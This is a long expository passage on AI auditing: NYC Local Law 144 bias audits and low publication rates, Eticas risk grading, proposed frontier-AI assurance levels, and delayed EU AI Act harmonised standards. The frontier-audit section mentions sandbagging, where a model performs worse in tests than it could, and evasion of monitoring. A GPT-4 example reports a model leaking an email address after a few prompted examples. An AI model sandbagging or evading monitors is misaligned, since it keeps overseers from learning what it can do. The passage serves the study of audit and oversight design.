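*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposed a five-stage procedure for internal auditors to follow before a company releases a product. The procedure draws on practice in industries such as medical devices and finance.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify what the product is for and whom it could harm | The product team's requirements and statement of principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
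| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and how, and start a list of ways it could fail | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, review of earlier design records, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather the existing documentation and look for gaps | The product team's model cards and datasheets; the auditors' checklist |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
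| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Final risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems (written jointly with the engineers), design history file, summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy that has two clients. One wants a program that triggers the camera in a photo booth when the customer smiles. At first the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer, but during mapping the auditors realise that the booth could exclude people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The datasheet shows that 78% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, and the program performs worse in tests on under-represented groups. The consultancy could retrain the program on more varied photographs and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

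The second client wants a tool that screens reports of possible child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. Here the audit may lead the consultancy to delay or cancel the project.

Raji and colleagues warn that an internal audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. If a product team has not documented its work, the auditors may have to write the missing documents, and they then partly check their own work. The procedure also has no pass mark, so if the smile detector works better for some groups than for others, the company has to decide how large a difference it will accept.

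### New York City makes bias audits compulsory

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

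The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for interviews:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.75 |

American employment lawyers often check such a ratio against the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. The ratio here is 0.75, and the tool would have to select ten more women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.4, and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

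The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 does not require a test for age or disability. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

A good impact ratio is also weak evidence of a good tool. In a large pool of applicants, a lottery would produce ratios close to 1 without identifying anyone suited to the job. In a small pool, the ratio can change a great deal by chance. If a tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. The city therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted a fifth of the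 impact ratios for this reason. Most of these were for Indigenous groups, who were among the applicants most in need of protection.

Employers usually lease these tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's model and training data. An employer may also pool its results with those of other employers that use the same model. A pooled ratio of 0.9 could hide a much lower ratio at one employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore audit the same tool differently and both comply with the law.

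### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, as well as the employers' pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked everything the students found and then invited the employers to correct errors.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
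|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers published both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the employers on the list hire Cornell graduates, but the list also included some that the researchers had found in a pilot search for published audits. The share of employers with an audit is therefore probably lower in the city as a whole.

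These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might not know about the law, might have hidden the report deep in its website or might have decided that the law does not apply. The city applies the law to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies using identical software could therefore have different duties if one describes the score as a minor factor. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

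The "null compliance" in the study's title means that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The city did not create a public register of the tools in use, which would have given the researchers a total to compare with the number of audits.

The audits that employers published looked favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools might be that even-handed, but interviews with auditors in a companion study suggest that some employers withheld unfavourable audits. The auditors reported that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. *Null Compliance* also found that one employer had removed a report with low ratios for two groups. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could attract an EEOC investigation or a lawsuit, either of which could cost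 far more than the city's fines.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Publication therefore remained low after the law's first few months.

### A state audit of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of the consultancy DCI, describes the review in detail. DCI sells the bias audits the law requires and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

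The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, reviewed DCWP's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

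The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. They found at least 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one problem. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results, but nobody had fully investigated them. DCWP had not followed its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

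*Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

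Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes an agency with a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

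It is unknown whether the bias audits have reduced discrimination, because the published reports are too few, and probably too selective, to show a trend. New York's experience is better evidence about how to design audit laws. Most employers published nothing under the city's law, which let them decide whether they were covered and required them to publish figures that could be used against them in court.

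### How a test result becomes a grade

An auditor who wants to give a verdict as well as a number has to decide how bad each result is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* shows how one audit firm does this, using the risk that a chatbot will reveal personal data. The example uses published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, so it is not evidence about current models.

The test puts someone's email address into the model's input and measures how often the model reveals it. The model never did so when asked directly. After one example of a model disclosing such data, it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. Eticas converts each rate into a severity on a scale from 0 to 5, which gives 1, 4 and 5. The highest severity determines the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest available. Averaging the three rates to 45% would hide both the model's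 resistance to a direct request and its failure after as little as one example.

The thresholds depend on how the leak occurs. The worst severity, 5, begins at a leak rate of 60% for data that someone entered into the conversation, but at 30% for data that the model memorised during training, because the person concerned may not know that the model holds it. A leak rate of 51% therefore has a severity of 4 for data entered into the conversation and would have a severity of 5 for memorised data.

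These choices are reasonable, but another firm could make different ones, so a buyer comparing a product graded B by Eticas with one graded C by a competitor cannot tell which is safer. Eticas describes the thresholds as a first attempt and has not published those for its other risks.

### What ISO/IEC 42007 would settle

A conformity assessment scheme is a set of rules for one kind of assessment. It specifies what the assessor examines, which requirements apply, who is competent to do the work, what evidence the assessor needs and how long the result is valid. Local Law 144 settled a few of these points, including the annual deadline and the impact ratio, but left many others to employers and auditors.

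ISO/IEC 42007 would give the designers of such schemes a common framework. A city could use it to check that a new audit law covered access and evidence, and an industry association could use it to design a certificate for medical AI. The designers would still have to choose the requirements for a particular product. New York, for example, would have to set its own minimum impact ratio if it wanted one.

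The text is still a draft international standard. OIML has urged its member states to contribute to it because the same questions arise for AI in regulated measuring instruments. Even if the draft passes without technical changes, buyers won't see certificates based on it until someone has written a certification scheme and assessors have learned to use it.

### Auditing the developers of frontier models

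A hiring tool does one job, but a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs many versions of a general-purpose model and can use some of them internally before releasing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of audit for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. The project came from AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The paper has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse the whole proposal. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that assess AI or other products and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

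The auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest.

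A company's main public chatbot might be well protected while an internal version has fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's computers. The public chatbot can also change overnight if an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a conversation may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps. And if thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, they can run it without the safeguards in the public product.

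An auditor can therefore be more confident of a finding after seeing more of the company. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access granted at the levels below it. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only sophisticated testing reveals; any deliberate concealment |
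| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training records; safety documents; staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Hidden training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware; collusion |
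| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of hardware and sites at short notice by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The first two levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says about its training and procedures. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model under examination is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it could. Neither level is designed to expose a company determined to deceive.

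An assurance level describes how much confidence a finding deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily misread "AAL-3" as a mark of quality, so a report would need to state the findings as prominently as the level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, citing early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and the protection of trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with enough investment, but were uncertain about both dates.

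They also want audit results to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might review management once or twice a year, examine each major release when it comes out and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. A three-year certificate would perhaps suit the management review, but not the other two. New York's annual audits have a similar weakness, because a vendor can update a hiring tool many times between audits.

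Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) already gives auditors a simpler checklist for applying some of these ideas. It tells them to obtain a full list of a developer's models and compare it with the training records before choosing a sample, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best-behaved model. The guidelines also call for an independent assessment at least once a year and for evidence that the company has fixed earlier problems. Auditors can accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of the evidence, but should check what it covers.

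### Access and trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. Leaked weights could destroy a company's commercial advantage and give criminals or foreign governments a powerful model. Privacy law restricts access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. An auditor that works for several developers could also pass one company's methods to another. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

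A developer can use secrecy to control the result of an outside assessment. Developers usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An auditor who sees only what the developer selects cannot rule out that the developer withheld the worst results.

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already solve a similar problem when they share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop, and different members of the audit team could see different parts of the system. A secure computing environment could let them test a model without being able to copy it. The company should not be able to watch the tests either, or it could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic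 and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such an environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

These measures address the objection about leaks better than the one about competition. An auditor who understands a training method cannot forget it when moving to another client, so disputes over access would continue. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow. An independent mediator would settle disagreements about what counts as a good reason. Without a rule like this, a company could refuse every difficult request and still receive a favourable report on what it let the auditor see.

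### Independence, payment and an auditor of auditors

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses the auditor, just as a company chooses its certification body. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. The proposal for frontier audits would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit firms and developers. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also have to avoid getting too much of their income from one client.

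The audit fee would have to come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above. The levels that are feasible soonest would therefore keep the payment arrangement most likely to make auditors lenient. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported more honestly when a central fund paid them and others rechecked their work, which is a reason to require outside payment at lower levels too. An AI fund would need contributions from developers or the government, and someone trustworthy to assign the auditors. Both are easier to arrange than the hardware inspections that AAL-4 requires.

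Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit standards board to write the criteria for AI audits and discipline bad auditors. It would be modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the board's standards, and the board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The argument for a separate board is that it could work faster than SC 42, which needed more than three years to produce ISO/IEC 42001, while a developer may release several models in one year.

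A faster board would probably consult fewer people than a committee in which dozens of countries vote. It would also draw on the same small group of experts as the developers and the audit firms, so its independence would need protection. The board would be pointless if accreditation were loose, but strict accreditation could leave too few auditors for the work.

The Comptroller's work in New York supports at least one part of the proposal. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 companies as DCWP and found at least 17 potential problems, some concerning the auditors' independence, where DCWP had found one. DCWP already had the power to fine employers and could have asked the city's technology office for help. Besides legal powers, a board for AI audits would need enough staff to re-examine audits routinely, including those that nobody has complained about.

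## European law orders standards and receives them late (2023 to 2026)

New York passed its audit law without a standard to refer to, so employers and auditors settled many of the details themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets out what high-risk AI systems must achieve, and the EU planned for harmonised standards to explain how. The main duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but by then the Commission had not approved any standards to support them.

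### What the AI Act leaves to standards

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, law enforcement and the triage of emergency patients. The second covers AI systems that are safety components of products, such as lifts, that need a third-party assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

The duties are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not specify how many urgent cases a triage tool may miss, or how to count them. Since 1985, the EU has put essential requirements in the law and left technical details to standards, as the European Commission explains in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry.

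A provider that does not use a harmonised standard has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and authorities in different countries may disagree with its answer. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an outside assessor designated by a national authority.

The Commission orders standards through a formal request, which the member states must approve and which CEN and CENELEC can refuse. JTC 21 then writes the drafts while Commission officials observe and advise on the law. Seven officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. The Commission checks each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission can restrict or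 withdraw the citation.

The Commission could not simply adopt SC 42's documents because its checklist requires a standard to be consistent with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. TS 4213 lets testers choose their own measures and pass marks. This freedom is useful in a general standard, but it is a weakness in one used to decide whether authorities presume a product to be lawful.

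### The same ten subjects, requested twice

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. It asked for standards on ten subjects:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
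- conformity assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request. It kept the same ten subjects but updated the requirements to follow the final text of the Act. Where applicable, the standards had to include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". They also had to help reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

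Each standard must also state which parts of the Act it covers. A company that follows a standard on logging would still have to show by other means that its data are good enough.

Neither request covered general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers the models' developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

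### How the deadlines slipped

The first deadline was April 2025, less than two years after the request. CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC reviewed every draft, using the checklist they would later apply to the finished standards.

They found faults mainly in the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Such faults are hard to repair in two months. For example, the risk management draft might require a provider to watch for a failure that the logging draft does not require the system to record. Neither working group could fix that alone, and a change to one document may require changes to others.

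CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. The new request of 23 June set the next deadline for 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later. It also gave them two months to submit an updated work programme, which could arrive about a week before the standards were due. They missed the 31 August deadline too, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

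In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

The duties for Annex III systems now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in Annex I products start a year later, on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, attribute the postponement partly to late standards and partly to delays in appointing national authorities and setting up conformity assessment.

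The postponement also affects products sold after the new dates. A company that first sells a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling it in 2028 and later without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The extra 16 months therefore allow more systems onto the market under the old conditions, and some of those systems could stay there for years.

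Supporters of the delay argue that without it, companies would have spent money on their own interpretations and then had to redo the work when the standards came out. This is a real cost, especially for small firms. But harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act's duties were clear enough for companies to begin testing their products and documenting their data. The delay also makes job applicants and patients wait longer for the Act's protections.

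The postponement also gives companies an incentive to delay the standards they help to write, because late standards have now delayed the companies' own duties. The official accounts do not suggest that anyone stalled deliberately. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, which weakens the incentive for further delay.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 already set requirements for managing AI, and adopting it for this purpose could have saved years of work by JTC 21. The Commission assessed the standard and rejected it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cites "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

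| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What risk means | The "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad | How likely harm is, combined with how severe it would be |
| What is at risk | The organisation's objectives | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who decides what is acceptable | The organisation, using its own criteria | The provider, after reducing the risk as far as technically feasible through design |
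| Purpose of the management system | To help the organisation manage AI responsibly and meet its objectives | To ensure that the provider complies with the Act |

Suppose the maker of the triage tool is considering a faster version. The current version underrates the urgency of six in every 10,000 elderly patients, while the faster one would do so for 12. Managers expect the faster version to win contracts with five more hospitals and the extra lawsuits to cost less than those contracts bring in.

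Under the ISO/IEC definition, the possible contracts and lawsuits are both risks, because both are uncertain effects on the firm's objectives. The managers could conclude that the balance is favourable. Under the AI Act's definition, the potential gain from the contracts is irrelevant to the size of the risk. The probability of harm has doubled, the harm could be death, and selling to five more hospitals would expose more patients to it. The current version is also evidence that a lower error rate is technically feasible.

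ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to assess impacts on individuals separately, so it could not ignore the patients. A cautious firm would probably reject the faster version under either set of rules. But the international standard lets the firm set its own limit, while the Act restricts how it can trade patients' safety against its other goals.

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can leave out controls from Annex A if it justifies the omission, whereas Article 17 lists 13 elements that every quality management system must include. A provider may adapt these elements to its size, but it cannot leave any out, including the reporting of serious incidents.

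An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful in Europe despite the Commission's finding. A certified firm already has assigned responsibilities, records and internal audits, and can reuse much of that work. But the certificate creates no presumption of conformity, so a supplier cannot use it as proof of compliance with the AI Act.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act

JTC 21 instead wrote its own standard, EN 18286:2026, which sets requirements for a quality management system "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk systems on the market or into service.

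The standard mainly supports Article 17, whose 13 elements cover a system's whole life. For the triage firm, they come to roughly the following:

- **Before release**, the firm needs a strategy for complying with the law, including a procedure for handling changes to the tool. It also needs procedures for design, quality control, testing and data management, and a list of the technical specifications it will apply.
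- **After release**, it needs a system for monitoring the tool in hospitals, a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and arrangements for communicating with authorities and customers.
- **Throughout**, it needs a risk management system, records, enough resources and a clear allocation of responsibility among managers and staff.

This differs from general good management in its procedure for changes. A retrained triage tool may need a new conformity assessment if the change is substantial, so the firm has to decide in advance how to recognise a substantial change rather than leave that to whichever engineer releases the update.

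The Act originally let microenterprises comply with some elements of Article 17's quality management requirements in a simplified way, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Manufacturers that already have a quality management system under another product law, such as the one on medical devices, can add the AI elements to that system.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable for the Act's purposes on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as reported by Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

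A provider that follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity for the quality management requirements it covers, which is more than any provider had before October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates, though, in saying "This standard changes everything". This first harmonised standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, is about the organisation, while the requirements for the AI system itself, including its data, accuracy and human oversight, are in Articles 9 to 15. No harmonised standard yet specifies how the triage firm can show that its tool is accurate enough.

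EN 18286 also depends on a risk management standard that JTC 21 has not completed. The quality management system must include the risk management system that Article 9 requires, so a firm can set up its procedures now but may have to revise them when that standard comes out.

### The other drafts

By October 2026, the Commission had cited only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, and the rest were still in development. The table lists the main documents at that time. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The division of prEN 18229 into three parts follows a 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

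| Subject | Article | Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
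| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The division of subjects has changed. An earlier plan for prEN 18229 put logging, transparency and human oversight in one part, and accuracy and robustness in another. In February 2025 the Commission found weaknesses in the standards, including how they fit together, and JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on that subject.

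European and international work are closest on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, began in SC 42, and JTC 21 planned to adopt it as a European standard. A log entry with a time, an input and an output differs little between countries, so a shared text is easier to agree on for logging than for risk management. The European part on logging can then deal with the AI Act's specific requirements.

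The amended law calls on the Commission to request further standards for products that must comply with both the AI Act and another EU product law, such as the one on lifts. These new standards are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet. Requirements for AI in machinery will instead be written into the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028.

### Why the standards are late

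In its 2025 request, the Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel". This explains the delay well for robustness and human oversight, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. It explains less well why EN 18286, the quality management standard, came out more than a year after the original deadline, since companies have followed ISO 9001 for decades.

The schedule was probably the bigger problem, because the Commission had allowed less than two years for the whole set of standards. SC 42 needed a little over three years to turn an approved project into ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 appeared about three years and two months after the first request, so JTC 21 worked at a normal pace for a standard of this kind.

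The law also changed while the committee was working. JTC 21 began with the Commission's proposal, and lawmakers did not adopt the final text until June 2024. The request reflecting that text came a year later, after the original deadline had passed. The experts could read the Act as soon as the EU published it, but some of their existing drafts were based on an outdated version.

Fundamental rights made AI standards harder to write than most product standards. A committee on AI has to deal with problems such as discrimination in hiring, where the acceptable level depends on law and values and cannot be settled by a laboratory test, unlike the weight a lift cable must hold. Engineers have little experience of writing such requirements, and the rights organisations that do often lack the money to attend every meeting.

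The same concern limited how much JTC 21 could borrow from international standards. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether the committee's reliance on ISO standards was a concern, the European Commission (2025) replied in January 2025 that its request contained safeguards. The 2025 version of the request allows harmonised standards to use international texts only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Writing European texts takes longer than adopting existing ones, but given what the Commission found about ISO/IEC 42001, adopting unsuitable texts would probably just have delayed the standards at the final review instead.

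Labour is another constraint. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the drafts, so the work competes with their regular jobs. A 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU included a request that national standards bodies support newly appointed experts and ensure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus. This suggests that the committee was losing time to newcomers' questions and to comments without national backing, though it does not show how much.

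Consensus rules make all these problems slower to solve because drafters must consider every comment from every national body. At its 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee evidently saw this stage as a bottleneck. But the same rules applied when the Commission set its deadline, so they explain the delay better than they explain why anyone expected the work to be done sooner.

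### Skipping the final vote

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment, and then a formal vote on the revised text. Under the exceptional measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI Act standard can skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. JTC 21 then addresses the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published.

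The measure saves a round of voting and, more importantly, the months of revision before it. But it also means CEN and CENELEC may publish a standard with faults that national bodies have already pointed out. Suppose an expert notices during the enquiry that the draft standard on logging does not require a triage tool to record when a nurse overrides its rating. The first published version could still have this gap. If the Commission cited that version, companies could rely on it until a corrected one replaced it.

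The Commission's own review guards against faulty standards, but it also limits the shortcut's benefit. If the Commission refuses to cite a standard because of a fault that the committee put off fixing, the shortcut will have saved no time. It works best for drafts that are already good, and the February 2025 review suggests that many were not.

EN 18286 did not use the shortcut, although its enquiry was due to start a few weeks after CEN and CENELEC announced the measures. National bodies still held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to a catalogue of CEN-CENELEC standards. The standard took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to the citation.

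### The Commission's fallback

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. Providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, so the lateness condition appears to have been met in 2025.

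The Commission has not used this power. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, because it valued the consensus and technical knowledge of the standards committees. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment, so in practice it treats common specifications more as a remedy for bad standards than for late ones.

There are good reasons for this caution. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, notes that the procedure for drafting common specifications is unclear. Requests for harmonised standards require consultation and member states' approval, and the drafts then go through a public enquiry. The Board wants clear conditions and safeguards so that common specifications do not undermine this system. To write ten sets of specifications, the Commission would also need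 many more experts than the dozen officials who reviewed JTC 21's drafts.

But a fallback that the Commission is reluctant to use puts little pressure on a late committee. As a compromise, the Commission could adopt common specifications for the one or two subjects on which JTC 21 is furthest behind, and replace them once the harmonised standards are ready. Unlike guidelines, these specifications would also give providers of biometric systems a way to avoid a compulsory outside assessment.

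The Commission preferred guidelines. It planned to issue non-binding ones if the standards were still missing, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which cites documents seen by the news outlet Euractiv. Guidelines are quicker to write and can reduce uncertainty, but they give no presumption of conformity.

The amended Act sets deadlines for some of this help. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for makers of Annex I products. It has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring AI systems after they are sold.

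The remaining standards also have little time left. A draft that takes as long as EN 18286 would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when providers' duties begin. A citation on that date would leave providers no time to apply the standard before they had to comply. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027. Unless JTC 21 finishes the other standards by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a third one.

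## Stating the uncertainty of AI results (2024 to 2026)

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers will mostly rely on test scores to show they reach it. Suppose a hospital will buy a triage tool only if it rates at least 78% of patients correctly. The tool scores 80% on a test of 500 patients. A different 500 could easily have produced 77%, so the hospital needs to know the margin of error before it decides.

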